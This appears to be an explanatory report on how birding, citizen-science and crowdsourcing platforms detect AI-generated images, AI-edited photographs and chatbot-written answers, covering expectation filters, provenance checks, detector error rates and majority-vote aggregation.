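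The filter catches some reports in which the observer relied on software to identify the bird. Merlin Sound ID suggests species from recordings, and Hosch receives reports of "comically rare" birds supported only by the comment "confirmed by Merlin". She notices these errors because the suggested birds are so unusual for the area. If Merlin wrongly suggests a common local bird and the observer believes it, the report passes the filter.

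### Camera metadata, edit histories and watermarks

Unlike expectation filters, which test the claim, provenance checks examine the history of the file. The simplest kind of provenance is EXIF metadata, which a camera stores with a picture and which includes details such as the time, the camera settings and sometimes the location. A platform can compare these details with the observer's report. If somebody reports seeing a bird yesterday but the metadata dates the photograph to three years ago, the submission contains an error.

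Metadata that matches a photograph's stated time and place proves little, because anyone can rewrite it with ordinary software, and a camera pointed at a picture on a screen will still record an accurate time and place. Missing metadata also proves little, because editing or exporting a photograph can remove it. eBird asks contributors to choose software settings that preserve metadata and warns that it may need the metadata in future to verify authentic images.

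Content Credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, are meant to be harder to forge. They attach a signed history to the file so that later changes to the history can be detected, but the signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole history. A member of the iNaturalist forum points out in *AI generated image passed the Computer Vision test* that a platform could block images whose credentials show that an AI tool made them, but a determined person would remove the metadata first.

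A watermark is a hidden pattern that an image generator puts into the picture itself, so removing the attached metadata does not remove it. It identifies only pictures from generators that add one. It also shows that a tool handled the picture but not what the tool changed, which a platform needs to know if it permits light noise reduction.

All three kinds of evidence are better at helping honest people prove that a picture is genuine than at catching dishonest people. Ryan reports that Lees wants platforms to adopt image authentication and metadata checks. A platform could demand full provenance for only the few records that its expectation filter flags, and ask those observers for the original file from the camera. Demanding it for all 15.7 million photographs a year would be unreasonable, since many come from people who don't know what EXIF metadata is. A forger would have to fake the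 original file too, which is harder than faking the first picture. An honest observer whose software altered the bird would often still have the original, and comparing the two would settle the matter in seconds.

### What an account's history is worth

Platforms also check who is submitting. On eBird, only regional editors and people who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can report another person's photograph as the wrong species. eBird may hide everything ever submitted by contributors who repeatedly upload artificial images, and it has a zero-tolerance policy for deliberate falsification.

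These measures work well on people who care about their accounts, such as a birder with ten years of records, but somebody who opened an account last week to plant one false sighting has nothing to lose. Streby and colleagues argue that eBird's public rankings and prizes also give some regular users a reason to cheat, and add that some employers now ask applicants for their eBird profiles.

The audit also shows how easily a person can fake a history. Each imaginary birdwatcher began with a random list of species supposedly seen before joining, and then submitted about two lists a month from places where other people had recently been birding. The account therefore looked ordinary by the time it submitted the unusual record. Nobody noticed that 196 new accounts were reporting from a few internet addresses. A long history is good evidence only if somebody has checked its contents, and eBird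 had accepted almost everything in these histories automatically. Xu and Malkin's survey showed that the approval rates of paid workers have much the same weakness.

A rate limit, which caps how much an account can submit in a given time, makes large-scale manipulation harder. If a voting site allows 20 votes a day per account, casting 2,000 in a day takes 100 accounts. The limit therefore works only if accounts are hard to get, and in 2017 eBird accounts were very easy to get. Identity checks make accounts harder to get, but the black market in accounts for AI-training jobs shows that people will pay to get around them. An identity check also establishes only who opened the account, so a verified worker with a spotless record can still copy every answer from a chatbot.

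### The oriole that became a blackbird

The edited photograph from Brazil is a good test of these checks because the person who submitted it meant no harm. The AI tool removed the epaulet oriole's yellow colouring, according to Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research*, and the result passed for a red-winged blackbird. The record was on iNaturalist, but eBird publishes more of its rules, so it is easier to work out how eBird's checks would handle such a picture.

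A report of a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil would almost certainly exceed eBird's limit, which should be zero. eBird would hold the record and ask for details, and the observer would point to the photograph, which the AI tool had changed. Hosch says that most flagged reports need no follow-up because photographs and recordings are usually easy to verify. But according to a caption on eBird's policy page, the similar edit by Lees and his colleagues would be expected to fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers. A reviewer who trusted the photograph might well accept the flagged record, and a suspicious reviewer would have to ask for the original.

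eBird also has an automatic check on photographs. The model behind Merlin Photo ID examines every upload, as eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media* explains, but it is deliberately cautious. It suggests a correction only if it is confident that the reported species is not in the picture and is also confident of another species that is known to occur in that region on that date.

Under this rule, Merlin would not warn anyone about the edited picture, whether the observer reported a blackbird or an oriole. If the observer reports a blackbird, Merlin also identifies a blackbird, which matches the report. If the observer correctly reports an oriole, Merlin still identifies a blackbird, but it shows no message because that blackbird is unusual in Brazil. The rule is sensible for ordinary mistakes, since a model that reports a North American bird in Brazil is usually wrong.

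| Check | Edited picture reported as a blackbird | Edited picture reported as an oriole | Edit that produces another common local bird, reported as that bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit by place and date | Flags it | Passes it | Passes it |
| Merlin's photo check | No message | No message | No message |
| Camera metadata, if still attached | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Signed edit history, if the tool wrote one and it survived | Reveals the AI edit | Reveals the AI edit | Reveals the AI edit |
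| Account history | Good | Good | Good |

The last column shows the most worrying case. If the tool had turned the oriole into another bird common in the same forest, the record would have become public at once. The ecologist would have received a false sighting and the classifier a false example, and neither the filter nor Merlin would have given a reviewer any reason to look. The case in the middle column does some harm too, because a classifier trained on the picture would learn that epaulet orioles look like red-winged blackbirds.

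The blackbird became famous because it was in the wrong country. iNaturalist holds more than 610 million images, according to the Irish Examiner, and users have flagged few of them for AI use. Edits that produce a bird out of place are probably overrepresented among those flagged, which limits what one can conclude from known cases.

### Discouraging AI use in paid work

Employers of paid workers can also act before the work arrives, by asking people not to use AI or by making it inconvenient to use. The best experiment on this is in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2025). The fieldwork seems to date from 2023, so the percentages are old, but the comparison between measures is still useful.

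Researchers hired workers on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, a task that is tedious for people but easy for a chatbot. To estimate AI use, they trained a classifier on human summaries written before chatbots were widely used and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. In a first study, 161 workers received no instructions about AI, and the researchers estimated with the classifier that about a third of the summaries were AI-written.

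The researchers also recorded whether workers pasted text. The classifier labeled 55% of the summaries with pasted text as synthetic, against 9% of the others. This difference supports the classifier's accuracy, because it had no information about pasting. A ban on pasted text would still be a crude filter. Just over half of the workers pasted something, and if the classifier is right, rejecting all of their work would have removed nearly nine in ten of the synthetic summaries but also more than a third of the genuine ones.

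The second study tested ways to prevent workers from using AI. Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine groups of about 80, one for each combination of three instruction conditions and three ways of presenting the abstract. Some workers saw a direct request not to use AI, some saw an indirect one ("Please do your best to summarize the abstract in your own words"), and some saw neither. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image that workers could not copy from, or on a page with copying and pasting disabled.

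With no measures in place, the classifier estimated that 27.6% of the summaries came from AI. A direct request combined with an image reduced this to 15.9%, a drop of about two fifths. When the researchers separated the effects across all nine groups, they found that the direct request, the image and the block on pasting each significantly reduced AI use. The 2% decrease with the indirect request could easily be due to chance. Employers who don't want people to use a chatbot should therefore ask them directly not to.

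Even a rate of 15.9% is too high for some purposes. In the earlier example of a close vote, one delegated label in seven, or about 14%, was enough to reverse the majority. The 15.9% comes from summaries, and workers may delegate labels at a different rate. Still, it gives no reason to think that asking workers not to delegate, and making it awkward to do so, can protect the result of a close vote.

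The measures also have drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords, which the researchers used as a measure of quality. Blocking paste removes one of the employer's best clues to who used AI, and workers don't reliably admit it afterwards. Strict heuristics identified 31 workers who had very probably used AI, and only 11 of them said so.

The image has almost certainly lost most of its effect. ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the researchers were writing the paper, and a worker can now photograph the screen with a phone. The direct request has probably lost less of its effect, because it doesn't rely on a limitation of chatbots. However, people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were more likely to use it for the task, and far more people use it often now than in 2023. Knowing that researchers were measuring AI use made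 no significant difference.

### What counts as unusual in a preference vote

An annotator comparing answers A and B could always choose either one, so no preference vote is as clearly suspect as a blackbird in Brazil. A developer could still try to build an expectation filter, using an existing reward model in place of the local expert. If the model scores A two points above B, it predicts that 88% of people will choose A, so the developer could treat votes for B as unusual and send them for review.

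If the prediction is right and 1,000 people vote honestly, the filter flags about 120 genuine votes, a false-positive rate of 12%. If another 100 workers copy their votes from a chatbot that picks A, the filter flags none of those votes. If the chatbot picks B, the filter flags all 100, but they still make up less than half of the flagged votes. The filter is useful only when the chatbot's choice differs from the reward model's, but developers often train reward models partly on the judgements of other language models.

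Flagged votes would also be much harder to review than flagged bird sightings, since someone who votes for the less popular answer may simply prefer it. If the developer discards such votes, the remaining data will agree with the reward model more than people do, and the next reward model will be even more confident. Streby and colleagues accuse eBird of creating a similar feedback loop. The accusation seems exaggerated for eBird, where observers can get a flagged sighting accepted by providing good evidence, but it would be fair for a developer who discards flagged votes.

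The exception is a question with a checkable answer. If one chatbot answer gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, a vote for it is out of range in much the same sense as the blackbird, and a developer can use such questions to test annotators. For other questions, the vote itself can't be unusual, so the developer has to look for unusual behaviour around it.

**Timing.** Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so someone who votes after four seconds didn't read them. But checking timing mostly catches careless clicking, which does less harm to a majority vote than copying a chatbot does. People who delegate to a chatbot can take as long as they like before submitting. In the experiments of Veselovsky and colleagues, workers who admitted using AI finished 21.9% faster than the rest, but the difference was no longer significant once the page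 made copying difficult. Timing is therefore likely to become a worse clue when a developer makes copying harder.

**Volume.** eBird automatically hides any checklist that covers more than 50 miles on land, because it is too imprecise to map, and reviewers hide duplicates of the same outing. Hosch follows up checklists with implausible times, such as one marked 1 am that clearly records a daytime outing. A developer could similarly set aside an account that votes for 20 hours without a break, or that submits more comparisons in an hour than anyone could read. Developers also need to count volume across accounts. None of the 196 imaginary birdwatchers submitted a suspicious amount, and only their shared internet addresses could have revealed them.

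A sudden change in an annotator's preferences may mean that a chatbot has taken over the job or that somebody else has bought the account. Suppose an annotator used to choose the longer answer 55% of the time and now chooses it 75% of the time. Over 100 votes, chance typically moves this share by about 5 points, so a 20-point jump is unlikely to be luck. Over 20 votes, chance moves it by about 11 points, so the same jump is only weak evidence. Checking for sudden changes therefore requires a long record from each account, and it can't detect a worker who delegated the job from the first day.

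Monitoring accounts for shifts also needs a strict threshold. If a developer monitors 10,000 honest accounts and flags every shift larger than two standard deviations, it will flag more than 400 of them by chance. Some real shifts will also be innocent, because the developer changed the mix of questions or the annotator improved. A flag is therefore a reason to review the account, but a poor reason to withhold pay.

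All of these signals depend on records, such as time, account and session, that are missing from a preference dataset whose rows contain only a prompt, two answers and a label. eBird can rerun a corrected filter over years of old sightings because it kept the date and place of each one. A developer who wants to do the same with votes has to store the equivalent details when the votes come in.

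## Reviewing single items by eye and with AI detectors

When a picture or text looks suspicious, a person has to examine it and decide whether it is genuine. Experienced reviewers can be very good at this, but they mostly rely on mistakes that AI models are making less and less often.

### Two mantises and a willow tit

Some fakes are easy to spot. The Star's *Why scientists are worried about AI-generated photos of animals* (2025) shows a real photograph of a Beautiful Demoiselle, a blue-winged damselfly, beside an AI-generated picture of the same species. The generated insect has the wrong number of legs, so anyone who knows that insects have six can reject it. Its wings and antennae are also wrong, but only a reader who knows something about damselflies would notice.

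Kris Anderson has written about two AI-generated mantises, one anatomically impossible and the other plausible. In March 2026 he published *Synthetic Species*, which calls for the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for naming animals, to ban AI-generated images from taxonomy. By July he was writing about the plausible mantis, which clung to a branch by its hind legs and had the leaf-shaped shield of the real animal. A non-specialist who compared it with a general description of dead leaf mantises would have found nothing missing.

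It takes long experience to notice that a mantis's head and antennae match no known species. Even then, the mismatch doesn't quite settle whether the animal is fake, since a newly discovered species would not match either. The specialist has to judge whether a real mantis could look like that. Few people can do this, and Ryan points out that taxonomy is short of experts in general.

Two pictures are weak evidence of a trend, though. Different people may have made the two mantises with different tools, and Anderson can only write about the fakes he caught. In *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, an iNaturalist forum discussion, one member makes the seemingly fair objection that Anderson's first article is an opinion piece with no study behind it.

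In November 2025, a picture of a willow tit at a bird feeder appeared on a Scottish birding site. Willow tits are extremely rare in north-east Scotland, and the report excited birdwatchers on social media. Alexander Lees noticed that the bird's feet and beak were deformed and concluded that the bird was entirely AI-generated. He told Ryan that it was almost convincing enough to fool some ornithologists. As with the blackbird in Brazil, an expert looked closely because the claim was unusual, and a fake picture of a common bird such as a blue tit might well have gone unnoticed even with the same flaws.

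Hoaxers fooled naturalists long before AI. Ryan recounts how Linnaeus listed the Charlton brimstone, a yellow butterfly with a blue spot on each wing, as a species in 1763. The entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius later examined the specimen and found that somebody had added the spots by hand to a common brimstone. He could do this because he had the insect itself, whereas a reviewer on iNaturalist has only the picture.

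### Checking what surrounds the animal

Identifiers therefore also look at the rest of the record. One member of the same forum discussion checks whether the season, location and background habitat suit the species. A morel in October, for example, is suspicious unless it belongs to one of the two species that fruit then. The member also checks the account's other observations for implausible leaps between places. Identifiers already use this routine to find stolen photographs and false locations, and it should also catch carelessly invented sightings.

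It does much less against AI edits of real photographs, where the date, place and account are all genuine. But the background can still help. eBird shows a photograph of a Black-chested Mountain Tanager that was heavily oversharpened with AI tools. The software added false detail to the feathers and beak, and also to the branch the bird was sitting on. A reviewer who isn't sure what the feathers should look like may still notice that the bark looks wrong.

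According to iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image*, anyone can flag a picture they think is wholly or mostly AI-generated, and the site then replaces the picture with a notice. If the picture seems to be a real photograph that was altered, users can instead vote on whether it accurately depicts the organism.

Choosing between a flag and a vote is often hard. A member of the forum discussion *AI edited vs AI generated images* notes that Google's watermark marks both edited and generated pictures, so it doesn't settle the choice. Another member suggests considering how severe the edit looks, how new the account is, whether the account has other flags and how rare the species is. A vote seems safer in doubtful cases because a flag hides the picture from most users.

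### Fakes that iNaturalist users made themselves

iNaturalist users have also tested how good the fakes can get. In the forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a member typed scientific names into what was then a new Google model and posted the first picture it produced for each. The member thought the improvement over the previous version was enormous, and that even the insects were becoming hard to distinguish from real ones.

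Someone who had spent two years learning to identify non-biting midges then tested the model on that group. One picture looked nothing like the requested species, but the tester thought most people would see nothing wrong with the other. The tester still found faults in the number of antennal segments, the position of the wing veins and the shape of the genitalia, but was dismayed that the model had included the leg spurs.

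In another test, more worrying for reviewers, a member gave Gemini two of their own photographs, a sharp close-up of a moth and a slightly blurred picture of a jumping spider that mimics ants, and asked it to generate a new image based on each. The new spider picture was as mediocre as the original, with realistic blur and sensor noise. A participant in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* had previously suspected pictures that looked too good to be genuine, and wrote that the spider picture broke this rule. A reverse image search, which finds stolen photographs by looking for copies, would not help either, because the generated pictures are new.

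Some members would trust a sighting more if it had several photographs from different angles, since it may be hard to generate the same invented animal twice. This is sensible for now, but may not work for long if a model can already make one picture from another.

The tests were informal. Everybody in the thread knew that they were looking at fakes, and nobody counted how often people guessed correctly. One member proposed a proper experiment, in which test accounts would upload a limited number of generated pictures under the supervision of iNaturalist's staff. The staff could then measure what share of them users caught, which they can't learn by counting flags. The thread mentions 12 pages of AI flags against 422 pages of copyright flags, but the AI flag is newer, some of the flags are probably wrong, and good fakes don't get flagged.

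### How Wikipedia's volunteers deal with AI text

Wikipedia's editors have the same problem with prose. On 20 March 2026, after months of being overwhelmed by reports about AI text, they accepted a ban on using language models to create articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the rule's two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia.

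Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing is a long list compiled by volunteers. Language models tend to replace specific facts with general praise, for example by calling the inventor of a train-coupling device a "revolutionary titan of industry". They also call trivial facts significant, cite vague authorities and describe towns in the style of a travel brochure. The signs differ between models and change over time. Older models such as GPT-4 were more blatantly positive than newer ones.

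The volunteers warn editors not to simply fix the signs on the list. For example, an article about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide said that ABC News coverage had mentioned the restaurant, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". The source cited for the sentence did not exist. If an editor had deleted only the pompous phrase, the fake claim would have remained and been harder to spot.

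Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, stylistic signs alone do not justify sanctions, because some people write like a chatbot. Editors should consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and what else the person has recently written. Wikipedia allows the speedy deletion of AI-generated pages that no human has reviewed, but the criterion lists only the most objective signs.

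Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains newcomers to edit Wikipedia, combines software with human checking. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff were finding more and more text that looked AI-generated and used a detector called Pangram to investigate. The detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles. About half the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 reviewing those 178, and more than two thirds failed verification, meaning they made a plausible claim and cited a real source that did not contain it. By mid-2026, Wiki Education was automatically emailing participants whose text the detector had flagged, but it still did not treat a flag as proof (*Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026).

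This seems like the right way to use a detector. The reviewers could check whether a sentence was true, so they didn't have to settle who wrote it. A developer who collects factual text from crowd workers could do the same. This would not work for personal stories or opinions, where the developer cares who wrote the text and has no source to check it against.

### What makes researchers suspicious

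Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. The 44 who had noticed AI-written answers in their crowdsourced data described how they recognized them.

| Signal | Researchers who mentioned it (of 44) |
|---|---|
| AI-like writing style | 28 (63.6%) |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 (63.6%) |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 (43.2%) |
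| High similarity across workers | 14 (31.8%) |
| Leftover formatting marks | 14 (31.8%) |
| Close resemblance to known AI output | 13 (29.5%) |
| The worker admitted it | 9 (20.5%) |
| An automated detector | 5 (11.4%) |

Most of these signals are subjective. Formatting marks are fairly clear evidence, because few people type the asterisks that chatbots use for bold text into a survey box. Similarity across workers is also useful and can be measured, but only by comparing many answers. A worker who asked the chatbot for a short, slightly clumsy answer and waited two minutes before submitting it would probably show none of these signals. Researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience were more likely to have seen AI use (60%), perhaps because they are better at noticing it or because they have run more studies.

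Forty-one of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and 31 of those took precautions, most often a warning not to use AI (21) or an attention check (19). Ten disabled copying and pasting, and six added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Attention checks probably do little against AI use, because they were designed to catch workers who don't read the question, and a chatbot does read it. Of the ten who took no precautions, half were unsure what to do.

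The researchers also disagreed about what to do with suspect answers. Twenty-five excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis and six kept them without any special treatment (some did more than one of these). Seventeen rejected the submission and 17 blocked the worker, while 13 took no action. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that rejecting work on such uncertain evidence can punish honest people and discard valid data. They recommend that researchers publish their exclusion rules and run the analysis both with and without the suspect answers, which takes little effort and shows whether those answers change the results.

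People who worry about AI use were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the percentages may be too high for the field as a whole. Nine of the 155 respondents, who had not been told to avoid generative AI, said they had used it to fill in parts of the survey.

### How well detectors work on short answers

A detector's sensitivity is the share of synthetic items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Judging a detector requires both numbers, since one that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

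Researchers rarely know which crowdsourced answers are genuine. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and assumed that people had written all 1,441 answers. They asked four OpenAI models whether each answer was AI-generated and counted every flagged answer as a false positive. They also asked the models about answers from three surveys from 2023 and 2024.

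| Model used as detector | Average flagged, 2021 surveys | Range across the 2021 surveys | Average flagged, 2023–2024 surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 1–14% | 31% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10% | 5–23% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 33–59% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 36–56% | 54% |

Two of the models were useless, since they flagged about 40% of the answers that people had certainly written. The best had a false-positive rate of 6%, but this varied from 1% to 14% depending on the survey. All four models are now old, and they were general chatbots rather than specialised detectors, so current tools may do considerably better. The variation between surveys still matters, because it means a developer can't assume that a vendor's published false-positive rate applies to their own task. They could instead measure the rate on similar answers from before late 2022.

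Zhang and colleagues could not measure sensitivity because nobody knew which of the later answers were AI-written. The rise from 6% to 31% suggests that many were, but the later surveys also covered different topics.

They also tried an automated version of a check that some of the surveyed researchers did by eye. Before looking at the answers, they had four models answer each survey question at five randomness settings, which gave 20 sample answers per question. Software then scored how close each worker's answer was in meaning to the nearest sample. At a strict threshold of 0.9, where 1 means practically identical, this flagged only 0.16% of the 2021 answers and 2.12% of the later ones. At a loose threshold of 0.7, the method was useless because it flagged more of the 2021 answers (11%) than of the later ones (10%).

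The strict version makes very few false accusations but probably misses most AI use. If 30% of the later answers were AI-written, flagging 2.12% would catch at most about one in fourteen of them. The strict version also had an unplanned benefit, because answers with very low scores were often irrelevant to the question. One worker had apparently submitted a chatbot's reply that it would be glad to help but needed to know the question.

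Short answers are hard for any detector, and the answers in these surveys averaged between 14 and 33 words. If each word carries a little independent evidence about who wrote it, the evidence grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the random noise grows only with the square root of the length. A detector would then separate people from chatbots only about a third as well with a 30-word answer as with a 300-word essay.

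Velutharambath and colleagues review studies in which detectors trained on purely human and purely AI text did poorly on text that a person and a model had written together. In these studies, paraphrasing also sharply reduced accuracy. Mixed text is often permitted; Wikipedia, for example, lets editors accept a chatbot's copyedits. Even a perfect detector of AI involvement would flag such text, and somebody would still have to decide whether it broke the rules. Image detectors have the same problem, since iNaturalist allows AI noise reduction but not AI upscaling. Forum members also complain that the available image tools quickly go out of date.

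People who write in a second language are at particular risk of having their work mislabelled as AI-written. *Editing AI-Assisted Writing for Substance and Voice* (2025) mentions a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the Test of English as a Foreign Language. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the essays as AI-written. Many early detectors measured how predictable the wording was, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words. Newer detectors may have largely fixed this, but a developer should check before relying on one. Crowd workers come from all over the world, and a biased detector would remove some groups far more often than others, so the remaining data might represent people less well even if it contained less AI text.

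### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose a developer has 10,000 items and a detector much better than anything in the table above, with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate.

If 1% of the items are synthetic, there are 100 synthetic items and 9,900 genuine ones. The detector flags 90 of the synthetic items and 198 of the genuine ones. Only 90 of the 288 flags are right, or 31%. If 30% of the items are synthetic, the detector flags 2,700 of the 3,000 synthetic items and 140 of the 7,000 genuine ones, and about 95% of the flags are right. The detector hasn't changed at all. In general, if a share $p$ of the items is synthetic, the sensitivity is $s$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are right is

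$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

With this detector, flags are more often right than wrong only if more than about 2.2% of the items are synthetic. So the same flag that would be reasonable grounds for rejecting a summary on a platform full of chatbot users would be poor grounds for removing a photograph from iNaturalist, where AI pictures still seem to be rare. (A developer can also work backwards from the number of flags to estimate how much of the data is synthetic, which is part of auditing.)

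A detector misses more synthetic items when contamination is high. If the developer deletes everything flagged, the first dataset still contains 10 synthetic items out of 9,712 (0.1%), while the second, more contaminated dataset still contains 300 out of 7,160 (about 4%).

Having a person review flagged items makes the remaining flags much more reliable. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags in the first dataset and dismisses 90% of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, which raises the share that are correct from 31% to 80%. The reviewer has to read only 288 of the 10,000 items. But this holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If both tend to mistake smooth, formal prose for AI writing, the reviewer will confirm many of the detector's errors. Wiki Education's reviewers avoided this by checking the sources rather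 than the style.

The same arithmetic applies to people who detect AI text by eye. Wikipedia's advice page cites a 2025 preprint in which people who used language models heavily could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time, while people who rarely used them did only slightly better than chance. This suggests that developers who now give the job to whoever is available could easily improve detection by choosing heavy users instead. But the people in the study were judging whole articles, and they would presumably do worse on a 20-word survey answer.

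The advice page also says that an expert who tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably made one mistake. This is true only if about half of the pages the expert looked at were AI-generated. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 pages are AI-generated, and that the expert judges both AI and human pages correctly 90% of the time. The expert would correctly tag 45 of the 50 AI pages and wrongly tag 95 of the 950 human ones, so about seven in ten tags would be mistakes. The share of mistakes will be much lower if the expert looks only at pages that already seemed suspicious for some other reason.

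### Why a vote can't be inspected

All of these methods need something to inspect, such as the legs of an insect or the wording of a paragraph. A preference vote is only a choice between A and B, so a vote copied from a chatbot is identical to one that a person thought about carefully. Even a developer who knows which answer the chatbot prefers can't treat every vote for that answer as suspect, because many people may prefer it too.

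A developer could ask annotators to explain each choice in a sentence or two, which would give reviewers some text to check. But this would make each vote slower and more expensive, and the explanations would be about as short as the survey answers on which detectors did badly. Even a perfect detector would flag a worker who chose an answer honestly but asked a chatbot to write the explanation because they weren't confident in English, while missing one who copied a chatbot's choice and explained it in their own words.

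## Combining independent judgements

A project can put the same question to several people and compare their answers, since a single vote doesn't show whether the voter thought about it. Citizen science projects adopted this method because volunteers make honest mistakes, and different people tend to make different ones.

Imagine that five people look at a blurred photograph and say whether the animal is a cheetah or a leopard. Each of them is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

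$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.942.$$

If five people are each independently wrong one time in five, their majority is wrong about one time in seventeen. The Marquis de Condorcet published a general version of this result in 1785, showing that if voters are independent and better than chance, adding more of them brings the majority closer to certainly being right. The result does not cover people who copy a good chatbot, because their answers are no longer independent, even though they are still better than chance.

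### iNaturalist's Research Grade

iNaturalist asks for very few judgements. A record of a wild organism needs a date, a location and a photograph or sound. It becomes "Research Grade" when more than two thirds of the people who identified it agree on the species, according to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*. Two matching identifications are enough, and one of them can be the observer's own. If somebody disagrees, the record needs three votes against that one, because two out of three is not more than two thirds.

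Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that anyone can identify records on iNaturalist, and that experts' votes count no more than other people's. They add that most identifiers are experienced, which probably explains why such a low standard works fairly well. In a recent test by iNaturalist, 1% of Research Grade records had the wrong identification and another 8% were uncertain. Later identifications can remove the grade at any time.

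A weak point of iNaturalist is that its own software suggests species. A participant in the forum thread *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?* complains that one click on the suggestion and one follow-up agreement is a fairly low standard for scientific data. How low depends on whether the second person judged independently. If two people judge independently, each is right 80% of the time, and there is only one plausible look-alike, they will agree on the right species for 64% of records and on the wrong one for 4%, so about 94% of the records they agree on are correct. If both simply accept a suggestion from software that is right 80% of the time, they agree on every record, but only 80% are correct.

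### Snapshot Serengeti's test against experts

Zooniverse, a platform that hosts hundreds of volunteer research projects, usually asks more people. It reached a billion classifications in June 2026, according to the University of Minnesota (2026). One of its projects, Snapshot Serengeti, set up 225 automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park. By 2013 the cameras had produced 1.2 million sets of pictures, and volunteers had made 10.8 million classifications of them (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015, *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*).

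The project stopped showing a picture to volunteers, or "retired" it, if the first five people all clicked "nothing here", if ten people in total did so, or if ten people chose the same species. Otherwise the picture stayed in circulation until it had 25 species identifications. Volunteers therefore spent less effort on easy pictures than on difficult ones. They had no "I don't know" button, because people in an early trial had used it too much. The final answer was the species with the most votes.

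In a follow-up study, *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) compared these answers with an expert panel's on 3,829 pictures. The crowd agreed with the panel on 97.9% of them. Individual experts agreed with it on only 96.6%, partly because people get tired after looking through thousands of photographs and click on the wrong animal.

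The researchers also worked out how accurate smaller crowds would have been. The last column of the table shows how accurate a simple majority would be if each volunteer were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated.

| Volunteers per picture | Measured accuracy | Accuracy if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 85% | 85% |
| 5 | About 90% | 97.3% |
| 10 | About 95% | 99.4% |
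| 20 or more | About 98% | Over 99.9% |

The real crowd needed roughly 20 people to match the result expected from five independent ones, probably because some pictures are hard for everyone, such as one that shows only the back half of an animal, and because similar species fool many people in the same way. These are correlated errors, mistakes that several contributors make on the same items because they share a source. Human crowds were already making them in 2013, when nobody was copying from a chatbot, and AI has since made them worse.

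The errors were concentrated in rare species. Volunteers identified every giraffe and hippopotamus correctly, but when they settled on an aardwolf, they were right only half the time. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy remained low even with 30 volunteers. The method is also less accurate in some places. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* reports 93.5% accuracy for AmazonCam Tambopata, a similar project in the Amazon.

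The spread of votes gives a useful warning. Swanson and colleagues measured it with an evenness score, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes are spread equally over all the species that anyone named:

$$J = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of votes for species $i$ and $S$ is the number of species named. If 14 people say wildebeest and one says buffalo, the score is 0.35. If seven say wildebeest, five buffalo and three topi, it is 0.95. Of the pictures that scored below 0.5, 99.8% were correct, against 71% of those above 0.75. A project can therefore send the high-scoring pictures to an expert and leave the rest alone. But this relies on wrong answers being scattered. If most of the voters copied the same wrong answer, the score would be low and no expert would look.

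### Common Voice and OpenAssistant

Mozilla's Common Voice collects recordings of people reading sentences aloud, which developers use to train speech recognition. Other volunteers listen to each clip and vote on whether it matches the sentence. Two votes out of three decide the result, according to a reply in the Mozilla forum thread *How clips validation works?*, so a third listener is needed only if the first two disagree. If listeners were independent and each right 90% of the time, this rule would give the right result 97.2% of the time. When many people validate at once, a clip can be tied, for example at two votes each way, and stay in circulation, as a participant in *How does validating/ voting work, exactly?* points out.

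The closest volunteer-run equivalent for chatbot feedback is OpenAssistant, which Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote both the questions for a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. Other volunteers checked each message for spam and breaches of the guidelines, rated its quality on a five-point scale, and ranked competing answers to the same question. The published settings specify three reviews of each message and three rankings of each set of competing answers.

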